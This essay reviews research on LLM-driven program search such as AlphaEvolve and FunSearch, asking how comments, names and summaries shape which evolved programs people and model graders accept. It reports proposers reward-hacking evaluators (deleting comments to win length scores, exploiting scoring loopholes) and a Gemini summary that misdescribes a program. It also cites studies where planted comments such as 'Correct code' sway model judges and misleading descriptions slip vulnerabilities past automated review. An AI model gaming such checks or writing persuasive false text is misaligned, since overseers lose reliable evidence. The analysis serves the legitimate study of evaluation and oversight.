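| Both, written together | 0.66% |

Thoughts seem to have helped a lot here, although three runs on one problem is a small sample, and individual code-only runs ranged from 1.25% to 3.53%. Similarly, the search in *SimpleEvol* (2026) did noticeably worse without written summaries of what it had tried.

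Weindel and Heckel got the opposite result. They kept a summary of each algorithm beside its code, as Liu and colleagues had done, and this made the search worse for every model size they tried. The summaries became more abstract as the search went on. One begins "Fuse multi-scale structural analysis with reinforcement learning-inspired adaptivity". The models then wrote programs for ideas they couldn't implement correctly. With the smallest model, 71% of programs failed to run, compared with 14% when the search used code alone.

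A theorem by Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, may help explain the disagreement. They compare a search over programs with a search over written ideas, in which the system writes code only to test each idea. Suppose that each search finds the option that does best on n sample problems, and that losses lie between 0 and 1. The expected loss, beyond the lowest possible, is then at most

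√(I(program; data) / 2n) for the search over programs, and

δ + √(I(idea; data) / 2n) for the search over ideas.

Here I is mutual information, so the square roots measure how closely a search may have fitted its sample problems. An idea usually contains less information about those problems than a full program does, which is a reason to search over ideas rather than programs. But δ is the most performance that can be lost when one standard program replaces every program with the same idea. If programs that share an idea perform about equally well, δ is small. A phrase like the one about multi-scale analysis fits both good and bad programs, so δ would be large and the text would be a poor guide to performance.

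Nguyen and colleagues found that searching over ideas often worked better than searching over code, and that combining the two worked better still. Searching over ideas scores the text indirectly, because an idea survives only if the code written from it does well. But this selects ideas for being useful to the proposer. A wrong explanation can lead to good code, and it would then survive like a correct one.

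None of these experiments tested ordinary comments. Liu and colleagues removed a separate description, and with it a step in which the model planned before it wrote code. Novikov and colleagues showed that AlphaEvolve does worse without background information in its prompts, but they didn't try removing comments from the programs. No published experiment appears to have removed comments while leaving the code alone. Such an experiment would be simple to run, since software can delete comments automatically before a program enters the database. If the scores stayed the same, the comments had been changing without affecting the search.

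### Whether comments become more persuasive

Text could also survive because reviewers like it, but only if their choices affect which programs continue. The studies above had no such reviewers, so they couldn't have detected this. No published study appears to show comments becoming more persuasive during a search.

The closest evidence comes from Weindel and Heckel, who saw summaries become more abstract. This happened without human selection, so the model's tendency to build on its own phrases is a more likely cause than pressure to impress readers. Some readers may find an abstract summary more impressive, but Weindel and Heckel didn't ask any.

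A single run also has few steps in which persuasive wording could build up. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically four edits away from the starting program in competitive programming and six in mathematics. Even the 15 mutations behind AlphaEvolve's matrix program are few by the standards of evolution. If its comments sound convincing, the proposer probably wrote them that way from the start.

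To test whether comments become more persuasive over a run, researchers could attach early and late comments to the same code and ask reviewers whether they would accept the program. They would also need comments from a chain in which nothing is selected, like the one Gurkan and colleagues used. If those comments became equally persuasive, the change would come from the proposer's own drift rather than from anyone's approval.

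## Making readability part of the score

Reviewers' tastes rarely affect which programs the search keeps during a run, because people pick programs between runs or afterward. But a user can add readability to the evaluator's score, and readability then affects selection at every step.

Google Cloud asks users for evaluation code that returns one overall number, which AlphaEvolve maximises, along with the separate scores behind it and some text about what went wrong. AlphaEvolve includes this feedback in later prompts to the proposer. A user who wants readable code has to choose how to measure readability and how much performance to give up for it.

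| Source of the readability score | What goes in | What earns a high score | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A structural measure | The length or structure of the code | Small code with few branches | Code can shrink without getting clearer |
| A language model as grader | The full text, including comments and names | Code that the model considers simple | Claims and wording can sway the grade |
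| Human ratings | People's opinions of a sample of programs | Code that resembles what people rated highly | People can't rate every candidate, and a model of their ratings has gaps |

### What simpler code is good for

Researchers in genetic programming have long struggled with bloat, where programs keep growing after their scores have stopped improving. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) links bloat to overfitting, because when larger programs are allowed, there are more possible programs and one is more likely to fit the test cases by luck.

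A simple textbook bound makes the point. Suppose a search can pick any program that fits in b bits, and the evaluator measures each program's average loss, between 0 and 1, on n independent test cases. There are fewer than 2^(b+1) such programs. With 95% probability, none of them has an expected loss on new cases that exceeds its measured loss by more than

√(((b + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

With 10,000 test cases, this limit is 0.12 for programs of 400 bits and 0.37 for programs of 4,000 bits. These are worst cases, and real programs usually do better. Comments don't count towards b, because a program behaves the same without them.

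Overfitting matters for a rule that has to assign future jobs to machines, but not for a cap set, which stays valid however long the program that generates it is. Short programs may still be a good place to look for cap sets. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts the FunSearch researchers' conjecture that their system works because it favours solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can generate them. Writing out the 512 vectors of the record cap set takes 4,096 digits, while the evolved function that produces them is far shorter.

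Limiting size can also speed up a search. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) uses a language model to evolve one component of a system that fits formulas to data. The code grew excessively until a control on bloat was added, which kept the best programs to about 50 lines and made the scores improve faster. Novikov and colleagues report a more general effect in AlphaEvolve, where optimising several scores often improves the one the user cares about. They suggest this happens because the prompts then contain a wider variety of good programs.

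Simpler code should also make mistakes easier to find. *Combinatorial Optimization for All* (2025) cites research in which code with more branching had more bugs, though difficult tasks may lead to both more branching and more bugs. The paper also compares versions of ten optimisation algorithms rewritten by several language models. Claude's versions had the least branching on average but lost some performance. A few versions by other models were simpler than the originals and also performed better.

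### Counting structure

The easiest measure of readability is length. FunSearch leaves length out of the score and only gives shorter programs a better chance of appearing in a prompt. For AlphaEvolve, Google Cloud suggests adding code length or complexity as a second score, and reports that the system can shrink a file by up to 50% without hurting performance.

The same guidance warns that the proposer will exploit a naive measure. If the score counts characters, the proposer can improve it by deleting every comment. This is a reward hack, since it removes explanations that a reader needs. It also removes any false or persuasive comments, so the damage depends on what the comments contained.

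A readability measure can also reward false comments. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) treats a high density of comments, good naming and little branching as signs of readable code. A search that maximised comment density could add comments to every line, and false comments would raise the score as much as true ones.

Google Cloud recommends measures that ignore comments, such as cyclomatic complexity, which van Stein and colleagues define as the number of linearly independent paths through the code. Take this five-line function, which counts the twos in a vector:

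```python
def priority(v):
    score = 0
    for x in v:
        if x == 2: score += 1
    return score
```

Its complexity is calculated from a graph with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move from one step to the next. The five steps are setting the score to zero, checking for another entry, comparing the entry with 2, adding 1, and returning the score. There are six arrows: one into the loop check, two out of it, two out of the comparison, and one from the addition back to the loop check. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of nodes plus two, which is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. A quicker method is to count the decisions, here the `for` and the `if`, and add one.

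Replacing the body with `return v.count(2)` gives the same result with a complexity of 1, and most programmers would find it clearer. But a search could also turn ten plain `if` statements into one dense line of arithmetic, which would lower the complexity from 11 to 1 while making the code harder to follow.

Google Cloud's other suggestion is to count the nodes of the abstract syntax tree, the structure that a computer builds from code before running it. The tree leaves out ordinary comments, and a variable takes up one node whether its name is `x` or `verified_optimal_score`. In Python, a description at the top of a function adds only two nodes, however long it is. So a node count gives the proposer no reason to add or remove persuasive text.

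These measures contain almost no human model. The only information about people in them is someone's belief that small code is easier to read and the weight someone gave them in the score, and a longer search can't extract any more. A search that exploits a node count will find odd ways to use fewer nodes, but it won't identify which comments reviewers trust.

But such measures are poor guides to what people find clear. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (Simões and Venson, 2025) describes earlier research that compared 121 measures of code, documentation and developers with how well people felt they understood the code. Each measure alone correlated only weakly, and combinations were still too inaccurate for practical use.

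A weak measure can still be useful if people make the final choice. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict a player's next move in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. One score measured the accuracy of the predictions. The other was Halstead effort, an estimate of how long a program takes to understand. It starts from the operators in the code, such as plus signs, and the operands, such as variables and numbers:

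effort = (distinct operators / 2) × (total operands / distinct operands) × N log₂ n,

where N is the total number of operators and operands, and n is the number of distinct ones. Consistently renaming the variables leaves the result unchanged.

Wang and colleagues looked at the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity, rather than adding the two scores together, and chose the simplest of the most accurate programs. They did this once for human players and once for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both programs learn the value of each move and keep a model of the opponent, but the one for Gemini models the opponent in more detail. This comparison would be much harder if the programs were long and repetitive.

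### A language model as the grader

Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can either add a language model's grade for simplicity to a program's other scores or discard programs whose grade is too low. If the grade is added to the scores, every improvement in it helps. Discarding creates less pressure to please the grader, because improving the grade stops helping once a program meets the required standard.

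*Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (Brown, He and colleagues, 2025) shows why someone might want a model's opinion. The team used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to search for bijections, rules that pair each object in one set with exactly one object in another. A program could get full marks on the ordinary tests by listing both sets and pairing their objects in order, which is valid but gives mathematicians no insight.

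They therefore had a language model check each program. It was instructed to give a score of zero for cheating of this kind. It also graded whether the code matched its written description, and whether the program was simple, intuitive and informative about the structure of the two sets. The final score was a weighted average of these grades and the ordinary test results. Later prompts also included the grader's reasons and suggestions.

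In one of three problems, the search took 60 iterations to find a bijection that mathematicians already knew. The program came with a description of more than 600 words, including a sketch of why the rule is reversible. Brown and colleagues think such a text could help a mathematician write a proof, if someone checks it carefully. Here the text counted toward the score, since the grader was supposed to reward accurate descriptions. But the grader judged accuracy by reading, so a convincing false description could also have scored well.

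On an open problem about lattice paths, the researchers used a slightly unusual definition of a quantity called bounce. The automatic graders' comments were mostly about redefining it until the researchers changed the prompt. A human expert might have had the same objection but would probably have raised it only once. An automatic grader can repeat it for every candidate, and this will affect the search.

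A model grader stands in for a human reader. It learned what "simple" and "intuitive" mean from text that people wrote, and its input includes the same comments and names that a reviewer would read. It therefore contains a model of people, and the search uses it to grade every candidate. A grade from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 has 11 possible values, so it supplies at most about 3.5 bits. Over 10,000 candidates, that could add up to nearly 35,000 bits, compared with about 22 bits from a person who picks one program out of 20 five times. Much of this information will concern real simplicity, but even a small fraction about what else the grader rewards would be far more than reviewers usually supply.

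The errors can also compound. If the grader gives higher scores to programs that contain a certain phrase, those programs appear in more prompts, and the proposer has more examples to imitate. If the grader and the proposer are the same model, the proposer may already write what the grader scores highly before any selection takes place.

### Comments and names that sway model judges

How much this matters depends on how easily wording influences the grader. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 human-written programs from programming contests, in five languages, half of them correct. They removed all the comments and asked language models whether each program was correct. Then they made changes that didn't affect what the programs did and asked again.

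The simplest change was to add a comment at the top saying "Correct code". The table shows how this affected four judges' verdicts on the Python programs. The last column gives the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Value of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% → 92% | 37% → 49% | 2.3 → 1.9 |
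| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% → 88% | 37% → 48% | 2.2 → 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% → 83% | 19% → 35% | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% → 83% | 17% → 42% | 3.0 → 2.0 |

So two words made every judge more generous and its approval less informative. Comments suggesting an expert wrote the code had much weaker effects. Comments that described the wrong task made judges harsher, and GPT-4o accepted 60% of correct Java programs, down from 87%. A search with such a judge would favour comments that match the task description, whether or not they match the code.

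Some of the judges' preferences were unlike those of people. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with 24 random letters, Gemini accepted 48% of the wrong Python programs instead of 37%. Adding eight long functions that the program never used raised the figure to 53%. Human readers would probably find both changes annoying. A search scored by a model may therefore learn tricks that don't work on people. This limits how much it learns about its human reviewers, but it also makes the score a worse measure of readability. A node count would at least penalise the unused functions.

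Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the effect of the "Correct code" comment, which then raised acceptance of wrong programs by 7 percentage points instead of 12. But Gemini's overall accuracy on unaltered programs fell from about 72% to 67%.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had models choose between a correct and a wrong answer in 5,352 pairs from three kinds of coding task. Without changing the answers, they attached a note to each, for instance describing the first as confident in tone and the second as hesitant. With these notes, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer on code-writing tasks 93% of the time when it was correct and 92% of the time when it was wrong, so its choice depended very little on which answer was correct. But this model was hardly better than chance even without the notes.

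A GPT model did much better at the task, choosing the correct program about 80% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70% when a note described the correct program as long and detailed and the other as concise. It rose to 89% when a note called the correct program a refined version. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the GPT model with the notes favouring the wrong program, so the rise could reflect either a bias towards the label or more careful judging. The notes were also in the judge's instructions, where a proposer can't write, so a proposer could only make similar claims in its comments.

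Both experiments were about correctness, which AlphaEvolve's evaluator can test by running the code. Simões and Venson studied readability. They had nine models score 12 Java files from 0 to 100, ten times each. After they removed the comments, 38 of the 108 average scores fell, nine rose and the rest stayed the same. After they renamed variables and methods after vegetables and spices, almost all the scores fell. These reactions are sensible, since such names make a program harder to read. But they mean that a proposer can raise its readability grade by changing only the text, such as comments and names.

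Most of these judges are several generations old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews experiments with models that look for security flaws. Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, but with 100 samples a change of a few percentage points would be easy to miss. Shahriar and colleagues found that context, such as an earlier verdict of "safe", influenced all eight models they tested. It mainly changed how readily the models flagged code as unsafe, and had less effect on how well they told safe code from unsafe code.

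Alexopoulos and colleagues report the most worrying result for program search. They wrote misleading descriptions of code changes, refined them over several attempts, and got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past automated review systems in production use. Crude descriptions sometimes backfired by raising suspicion. An evolutionary search with a grader inside it also refines its text over many attempts, so it may still mislead a grader that resists a single misleading comment.

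### Ratings from people

Human ratings avoid the biases peculiar to language models, but people are too slow to rate every candidate. At a minute per program, rating the 100,000 programs that Google Cloud allows in one experiment would take about 1,670 hours. The practical alternative, which Google Cloud suggests, is to score the candidates with a statistical model fitted to people's judgements.

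Such models of readability are older than language models. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) traces them back to Buse and Weimer, who used 25 features such as indentation and line length to predict how people would rate code. Posnett and colleagues later got better predictions from only three features, and Scalabrino and colleagues added features based on the words in comments and names.

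A model of this kind is a human model because its only purpose is to predict what people think, but it can learn only what the ratings teach it. Simões and Venson also ran the classifier by Scalabrino and colleagues on their Java files. For one file that calculates simple statistics, removing the comments lowered the classifier's score by 12%, while giving variables vegetable names lowered it by less than 1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 6% and 78%, respectively. The people who rated the classifier's training code had probably never seen variables called `parsley`, so the classifier had no reason to learn that such names are bad. A search can easily produce code unlike anything that people rated, and the classifier's score is then a poor guide to what they would think of it.

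New ratings during the run would help, particularly for the programs that the classifier scores highest. A language model is not an obvious substitute for human raters, since its agreement with human ratings varies between studies, according to *Back to the Future* (2026). But each round of new ratings also gives the search more information about its raters, including which comments mislead them.

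People can also steer a search without rating anything. *EvoMaestro* presents an interface that lets a user watch the programs evolve, suggest a change, merge two programs or ban one. A ban reveals very little about the user, but a written suggestion can reveal much more, and the proposer can respond to it straight away.

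## How people choose among discovered programs

Unless a user builds readability into the score, the people who use the results settle questions of taste. Bäuerle and colleagues describe in detail how such people decide, based on their study of 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems.

### How the study worked

The participants were faculty and senior researchers from universities in the US and Europe. Some rarely write code, while others are proficient in Python. Each had a 45-minute introduction and could then run experiments freely on problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. After participants had used the system for three or four weeks, the study team interviewed them for up to an hour about how they worked and what went wrong. The team combined the interviews with records of every experiment and with messages from a channel that the participants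 shared with AlphaEvolve's developers. Two researchers separately labelled recurring patterns in the interviews and messages, then compared labels and settled differences.

The researchers work for the company that built AlphaEvolve, and the participants could ask its developers for help. The participants also had no strict limit on computing costs, so they could restart more often than most users can. The study is good evidence of what these mathematicians looked at, but it did not test what persuaded them, for instance by showing people the same program with two different descriptions.

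### What the mathematicians looked at

During a run, the participants used the curve of scores to judge whether the search was making real progress. Gains small enough to be rounding error or luck were a bad sign, while larger jumps suggested that the search was still finding new strategies. The participants often already knew what answer they wanted. One was interested in values around −0.5 and could see the scores getting closer, but didn't expect them ever to get there.

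The reviewers relied most on the object the program constructed, and on pictures of it, when judging a particular solution. These are harder to influence with wording than a summary or the code itself.

| What people see | Where it comes from | Can comments or names change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of scores | The evaluator runs each program | No |
| Constructed object | The program outputs it | No |
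| Picture of the object | Code in the evaluator draws it | No |
| Summary of a program | A language model describes the program | Yes |
| The program itself | The proposer writes it | Yes |

A proposer can't improve a score or a picture by rewording a code comment, although a good score can still come from a reward hack and a picture can hide a defect.

The participants also preferred simpler programs, although the evaluator didn't score simplicity. One let a run continue because "I wanted to see how other solutions evolved and whether simpler ones might emerge". Bäuerle and colleagues report that people waited like this because they wanted to rule out errors, learn whether a good result was luck or a new strategy, and extract an idea they could use on other problems. Waiting gives the person more programs to choose from, but it doesn't make the search favour simple ones, because the evaluator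 still ranks programs by score. The preference affects later programs if the person starts a new run from a simple one.

### Summaries written for the reader

Few participants opened thousand-line programs, so few saw the comments in them. Many more read the summaries, and they did so when deciding what to open. A misleading summary can therefore do more harm than a misleading comment, by drawing attention to a poor program or away from a good one. Comments may also reach people through the summary, because the model that writes the summary can read the comments.

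Bérczi's *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), one of the papers that came out of the study, includes a summary of this kind along with the program and the test results. The summary covers a whole run rather than one program. Bérczi's runs typically produced more than 5,000 candidates, and he found that the summaries helped him spot mistakes and dead ends and redesign the scoring.

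The run concerned Latin squares, which are n × n grids where each of n symbols appears once in every row and every column. Each row and column is a reordering of the symbols, with a sign of +1 if it takes an even number of swaps to put the symbols in that order and −1 if it takes an odd number. The product of these signs is the sign of the square. The Alon–Tarsi conjecture is that, for even n, the numbers of positive and negative squares differ. AlphaEvolve had to write a function that turns a square into one of the opposite sign, and turns it back when applied again. Squares that the function pairs cancel out, so a proof would only have to deal with the squares left over.

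Google's Gemini wrote the summary, in a confident tone. One new kind of move is "a major mathematical breakthrough". At least two other statements in it are wrong:

- Gemini explains the success of an early program by the property that "an odd permutation of rows negates the sign of a Latin square". Bérczi's own introduction shows why this fails for even n. Swapping two rows flips the sign of each of the n columns and leaves the product of the row signs alone, so it multiplies the square's sign by (−1)ⁿ, which is +1. The run used only even sizes.
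- According to the summary, the final program "flips signs whenever possible". For sizes above 8, the printed program first tries what it calls sabotage, a move that deliberately keeps the sign of a few squares. Only then does it look for a move that flips the sign.

The second mistake may have come from the program's own text. The description at the top of the function lists the flip before the sabotage, which matches the summary but not the code. A comment further down has the order right. We can't know which of them influenced Gemini, but a wrong comment could reach someone who never opens the program through a summary like this one.

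The summary also presents the sabotage as a way to improve a second measure, which checks whether the leftover squares all have the same sign. The program scored perfectly on this measure at all five sizes, but that means very little, because at four of them only one square was left over and there was no other sign to compare it with. At size 26, the program flipped 75% of the squares and left one over, which implies that only four squares were tested.

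Bérczi based a conjecture on this run, but also made the next tests harder. The second experiment used 100 squares of each size, and the evolved function succeeded on 85% to 100% of them. In the third, the evaluator first shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of every square so that a program couldn't rely on fixed positions. The new function flipped the sign of 98% of the squares at size 8 and all of them at the other sizes. This is much better evidence than the first run, and it doesn't depend on anyone's description of the code.

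Nothing suggests that the wrong statements misled Bérczi, who writes that his conclusions come from independent mathematical analysis. The confident tone is not a sign of selection, because Bäuerle and colleagues describe their program summaries as simple, single attempts by a language model, and nobody kept the versions that readers liked best. Gemini probably just tends to write this way. Developers could introduce such selection if they started choosing summary prompts by how often users open the programs described, since more exciting descriptions might lead users to open more programs.

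Researchers could easily measure how much comments influence people through summaries. They could have a model summarise each program twice, once with its comments and once without, and show each version to half of the participants. If the two groups opened different programs, the comments would have affected the choice even though nobody had read them.

### Repairing the evaluator and starting again

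The participants often had to fix an evaluator and restart because of a reward hack, even though a language model with a list of known hacks had checked each setup in advance. This automatic critic caught many problems, but new hacks still appeared during runs.

People also changed evaluators that were sound but unhelpful. One participant was trying to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible. The evaluator counted only complete solutions, so getting closer to one didn't improve a program's score. The participant suggested giving credit for slicing most of the edges, and a developer proposed a high penalty for missed edges so that complete solutions would still score highest.

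In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi studied a procedure that removes the singular points of a geometric shape step by step. He wanted a function that assigns each stage a rank that keeps falling, which would mean the procedure has to end. Some early programs exploited a loophole by basing the rank on the number of pieces the procedure had added so far. That number tracks how many steps have passed, so a rank based on it can keep falling whatever happens to the shape. Bérczi repaired the setup by restricting the information available to the programs and adding harder cases whenever a program passed too easily.

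In the combinatorics paper, Bérczi asked for programs that rebuild a network from copies of it that each lack one point. For one class of networks, his first evaluator compared networks by a quick fingerprint that different networks can share. A program could have matched the fingerprint without rebuilding the network, so he switched to an exact comparison.

Each restart is a step of outer-loop selection, and the participants restarted many times. But most of the information they passed on was about the task, such as which objects count as valid, and very little was about what they find convincing. A repair also applies to every later program, so a hack that depended on the old gap can't succeed by being resubmitted with better comments, as programs could in the earlier calculation for repeated review.

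Restarts still favour hacks that people fail to notice, because people stop repairing once nothing looks wrong. It can take a while to notice a flaw. In Bérczi's work on singular points, one evolved function had no violations on 71 test cases, and he formed a conjecture about it before finding a counterexample. He then extended the test set to 100 difficult cases and got a new function with no violations on any of them. This is stronger evidence than the first result, but it is still only a perfect score on a finite set of test cases.

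Poor records make this selection harder to correct for. One participant in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues said that "telling my experiments apart is really difficult", and one asked for a tree showing how the setups had changed. The more variants someone has tried, the more likely the best result is partly due to luck, so people who don't know how many they tried can't judge how much luck contributed.

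### Two cases where reading the code mattered

FunSearch's work on cap sets includes a case where reading a program led to a better result than the search had found alone. As n grows, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, where C is a constant called the capacity. Mathematicians know that C is at most 2.756, and they raise the lower bound by finding better constructions. One method uses admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set consists of vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 or 2 that satisfy two conditions:

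1. Every vector has the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same set of positions.
2. For any three vectors, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in some order.

FunSearch found an admissible set of the largest possible size, 792 vectors, for n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the evolved `priority` function. It compares each entry `el[i]` with `el[i - 4]` and `el[i - 8]`, and otherwise uses the position only through `i % 4`. So it treats positions 0, 4 and 8 as one group, positions 1, 5 and 9 as another, and so on. They checked the set and found that rotating the entries within any of these groups left the set unchanged.

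They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry. If such a set contains a vector, it must also contain every vector that the rotations turn it into, so the search can choose among whole classes of vectors. For n = 12, there are 14,641 classes, compared with 531,441 single vectors, and the reduction grows with n. The new searches raised the bound to 2.2194 with n = 15, and then to 2.2202 with a set of 237,984 vectors for n = 24. About four-fifths of the total improvement therefore came after people had read the code.

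The researchers found the clue in the arithmetic of the function's indices, not in persuasive text, and the printed function has no comments. They read the code to get an idea, which they then tested, rather than to decide whether to approve the program. A false clue would have led to a wasted search, but it couldn't have made them accept an invalid set.

In the second case, people had to find a short idea inside a long program. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, looked for pairs of permutations of n objects with a large d-invariant, a number that comes from the algebra of permutations. The best family they knew gave 2n − 4 for even n. They ran AlphaEvolve overnight, scoring each of a few thousand programs on every n from 10 to 50, and got much better results. For n = 32, the new construction gives 80, compared with 60 from the old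 one.

The winning program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It contained a simulated annealing routine (a standard method of random search) that the researchers believe almost never runs. It also searched through a large class of constructions but always chose the same one. Once they isolated the working part, they could describe it in a sentence when n is a power of 2. The first permutation reverses the binary digits of each position, so position 1 of 8, or 001, goes to 100, which is 4. The second also changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. Within a few days they understood why this worked and could prove it for every power of 2. They also proved that the permutations between the two, in a standard ordering, form a hypercube, which has the same structure as the on-off settings of a row of independent switches.

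This program was hard to read but turned out to be interpretable. Ellenberg and colleagues worked out which part produced the output. Without that work, a reviewer who preferred tidy code might have passed over the program, and one impressed by sophisticated methods might have credited the annealing routine.

They also searched the run's logs for keywords to see whether AlphaEvolve had taken the construction from existing literature on evenly spread sequences. They found no references to that literature, but they did find earlier programs that reversed binary digits. These had scored badly because they did poorly when n wasn't a power of 2. A slightly different scoring rule would have given them high scores immediately. So text that doesn't affect a program's score can help people find good ideas that scored too low.

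Even careful reading doesn't always produce an explanation. Romera-Paredes and colleagues manually simplified the program for the record cap set and got an explicit recipe for building the set from four families of 128 vectors each. Jordan Ellenberg worked on both their paper and a later one, which says that nobody has a satisfying account of why that cap set is so large.

### Choosing a program to deploy

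Engineers have an extra reason to want readable code, because they have to maintain it. The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres is short enough to analyse in full. Let c be the processing power that a job needs divided by what the machine has free, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The machine's score is then

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The last two terms cost least when c and m are equal, so the rule avoids using up a machine's memory while its processors stand idle, or the reverse. The first two favour machines with plenty of room. A machine where the job would take 10% of both resources scores −2.2, one where it would take 50% of both scores −3, and one where it would take 10% of the processing power and 90% of the memory scores −10.1.

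The published code is less clear than the formula because it names the two ratios `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. A residual is normally what is left over, but these variables measure the share the job would use. Someone who trusted the names would think the rule favors machines with little room to spare, when it does the opposite. So readable code can mislead people even when it is only a few lines long and works well.

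The rule passed tests before Google deployed it, and the names couldn't affect those tests. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the gain. The scheduler also limits the damage a bad rule could do, because it first checks which machines can run the job and applies the rule only to those.

Novikov and colleagues say Google chose AlphaEvolve for this task over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network instead of code. They cite better performance first, without giving figures, and then the advantages of code that people can easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Because the code was better on both counts, the case doesn't show how much performance the engineers would have given up for readability. It does show that human preferences can decide which kind of system gets used, before anyone compares individual programs.

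The chip designers validated a simple rewrite of the circuit's Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits. The software that later turns this code into a physical circuit independently found the same saving. So even if writing the change in Verilog made the engineers more willing to consider it, they had strong evidence that didn't depend on how it was written.

### What publication adds

Readers of a paper see only what researchers decided to show them. Bäuerle and colleagues cite three papers as examples of what came out of more than 2,300 experiments. Two of those papers, both Bérczi's, draw on about 40 runs in total. Most of the other experiments probably have no public record.

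Selective publication can make evolved programs seem easier to understand than they usually are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program in ten is interpretable, and that researchers publish half of these but only 5% of the rest. Then about 53% of published programs are interpretable. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest why researchers might choose this way. Their program was interpretable, it was a large improvement, and its output worked for every power of 2. They doubt that this combination was a coincidence. A program that people understand is more likely to lead to a theorem, which is easier to publish than a small numerical improvement.

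In mathematics, this selection mostly rewards understanding, because a paper that claims a theorem needs a proof, which other people can check without looking at the program. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) proves the hypercube result by a different route. Its authors weren't complete outsiders, since they thank Geordie Williamson, who worked on the original paper, for discussions, but neither proof relies on anything AlphaEvolve wrote in a comment. Where no proof is possible, a plausible story has more influence on what gets published. FunSearch's readable rules for bin packing are a disputed example.

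Some researchers reduce the selection by publishing their failures. Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly and those where AlphaEvolve fell short of known results. *Positivity in classical enumerative geometry* (2026) includes the false starts in a search for a formula that relates the entries of a table of whole numbers. AlphaEvolve's first formula had a wrong term, but it suggested that each entry depends only on its neighbours, which helped the researchers find the right approach. They print the approximate formulas to explain how they found that approach, but don't use them in the proof. Publishing failures lets readers see how often the system's suggestions were wrong.

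A language model's description of its own search can also end up in a published paper, where readers will take it as a mathematician's judgement. In both of his papers, Bérczi discloses that Gemini's reports on the experiments were a starting point for several sections. Some traces of machine-written text seem to remain, since the combinatorics paper twice refers to its own author as "the user". Bérczi did his own mathematical analysis, so this doesn't count against his results.

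## What reviewers can and cannot tell from readable code

People can easily follow every line of a readable program and still be unable to predict how it will behave. Interpretable code lets a reader predict what it will do and understand why it works. FunSearch's rules for bin packing are readable, but researchers disagree about whether they are interpretable.

### Packing items as they arrive

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next arrives. All the bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. The standard method, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. Two other simple methods are first fit, which uses the earliest bin with enough room, and worst fit, which uses the emptiest bin already in use.

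FunSearch evolved functions that score every bin, always including an empty one, when an item arrives. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that these rules used fewer bins than best fit. They also reported that several of the rules put an item into the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more space left.

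Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, asked how much a reader could learn from the code. Under their strict definition, a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. These rules would be interpretable if someone who read the code could have predicted that they would beat best fit.

### A long list that reduces to two numbers

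The rule c12 is for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers spread evenly between 20 and 100. Its code is a list of ten conditions and a default. A bin's score depends only on how much space it would have left after taking the item.

| Space left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
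| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The largest item takes up 100 units, so an empty bin would always have at least 50 left and scores 0.99. A bin that would have between 8 and 21 left scores less, so c12 never picks one. The list reduces to two thresholds, 7 and 21. If some bin would have at most 7 units left, c12 picks the tightest fit, much as best fit would. Otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 left, even if that means opening a new one.

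No decision depends on the scores dropping to 0.9 and then climbing again, though a reader might wonder why they do. Herrmann and Pallez point out that removing five of the conditions would have no effect.

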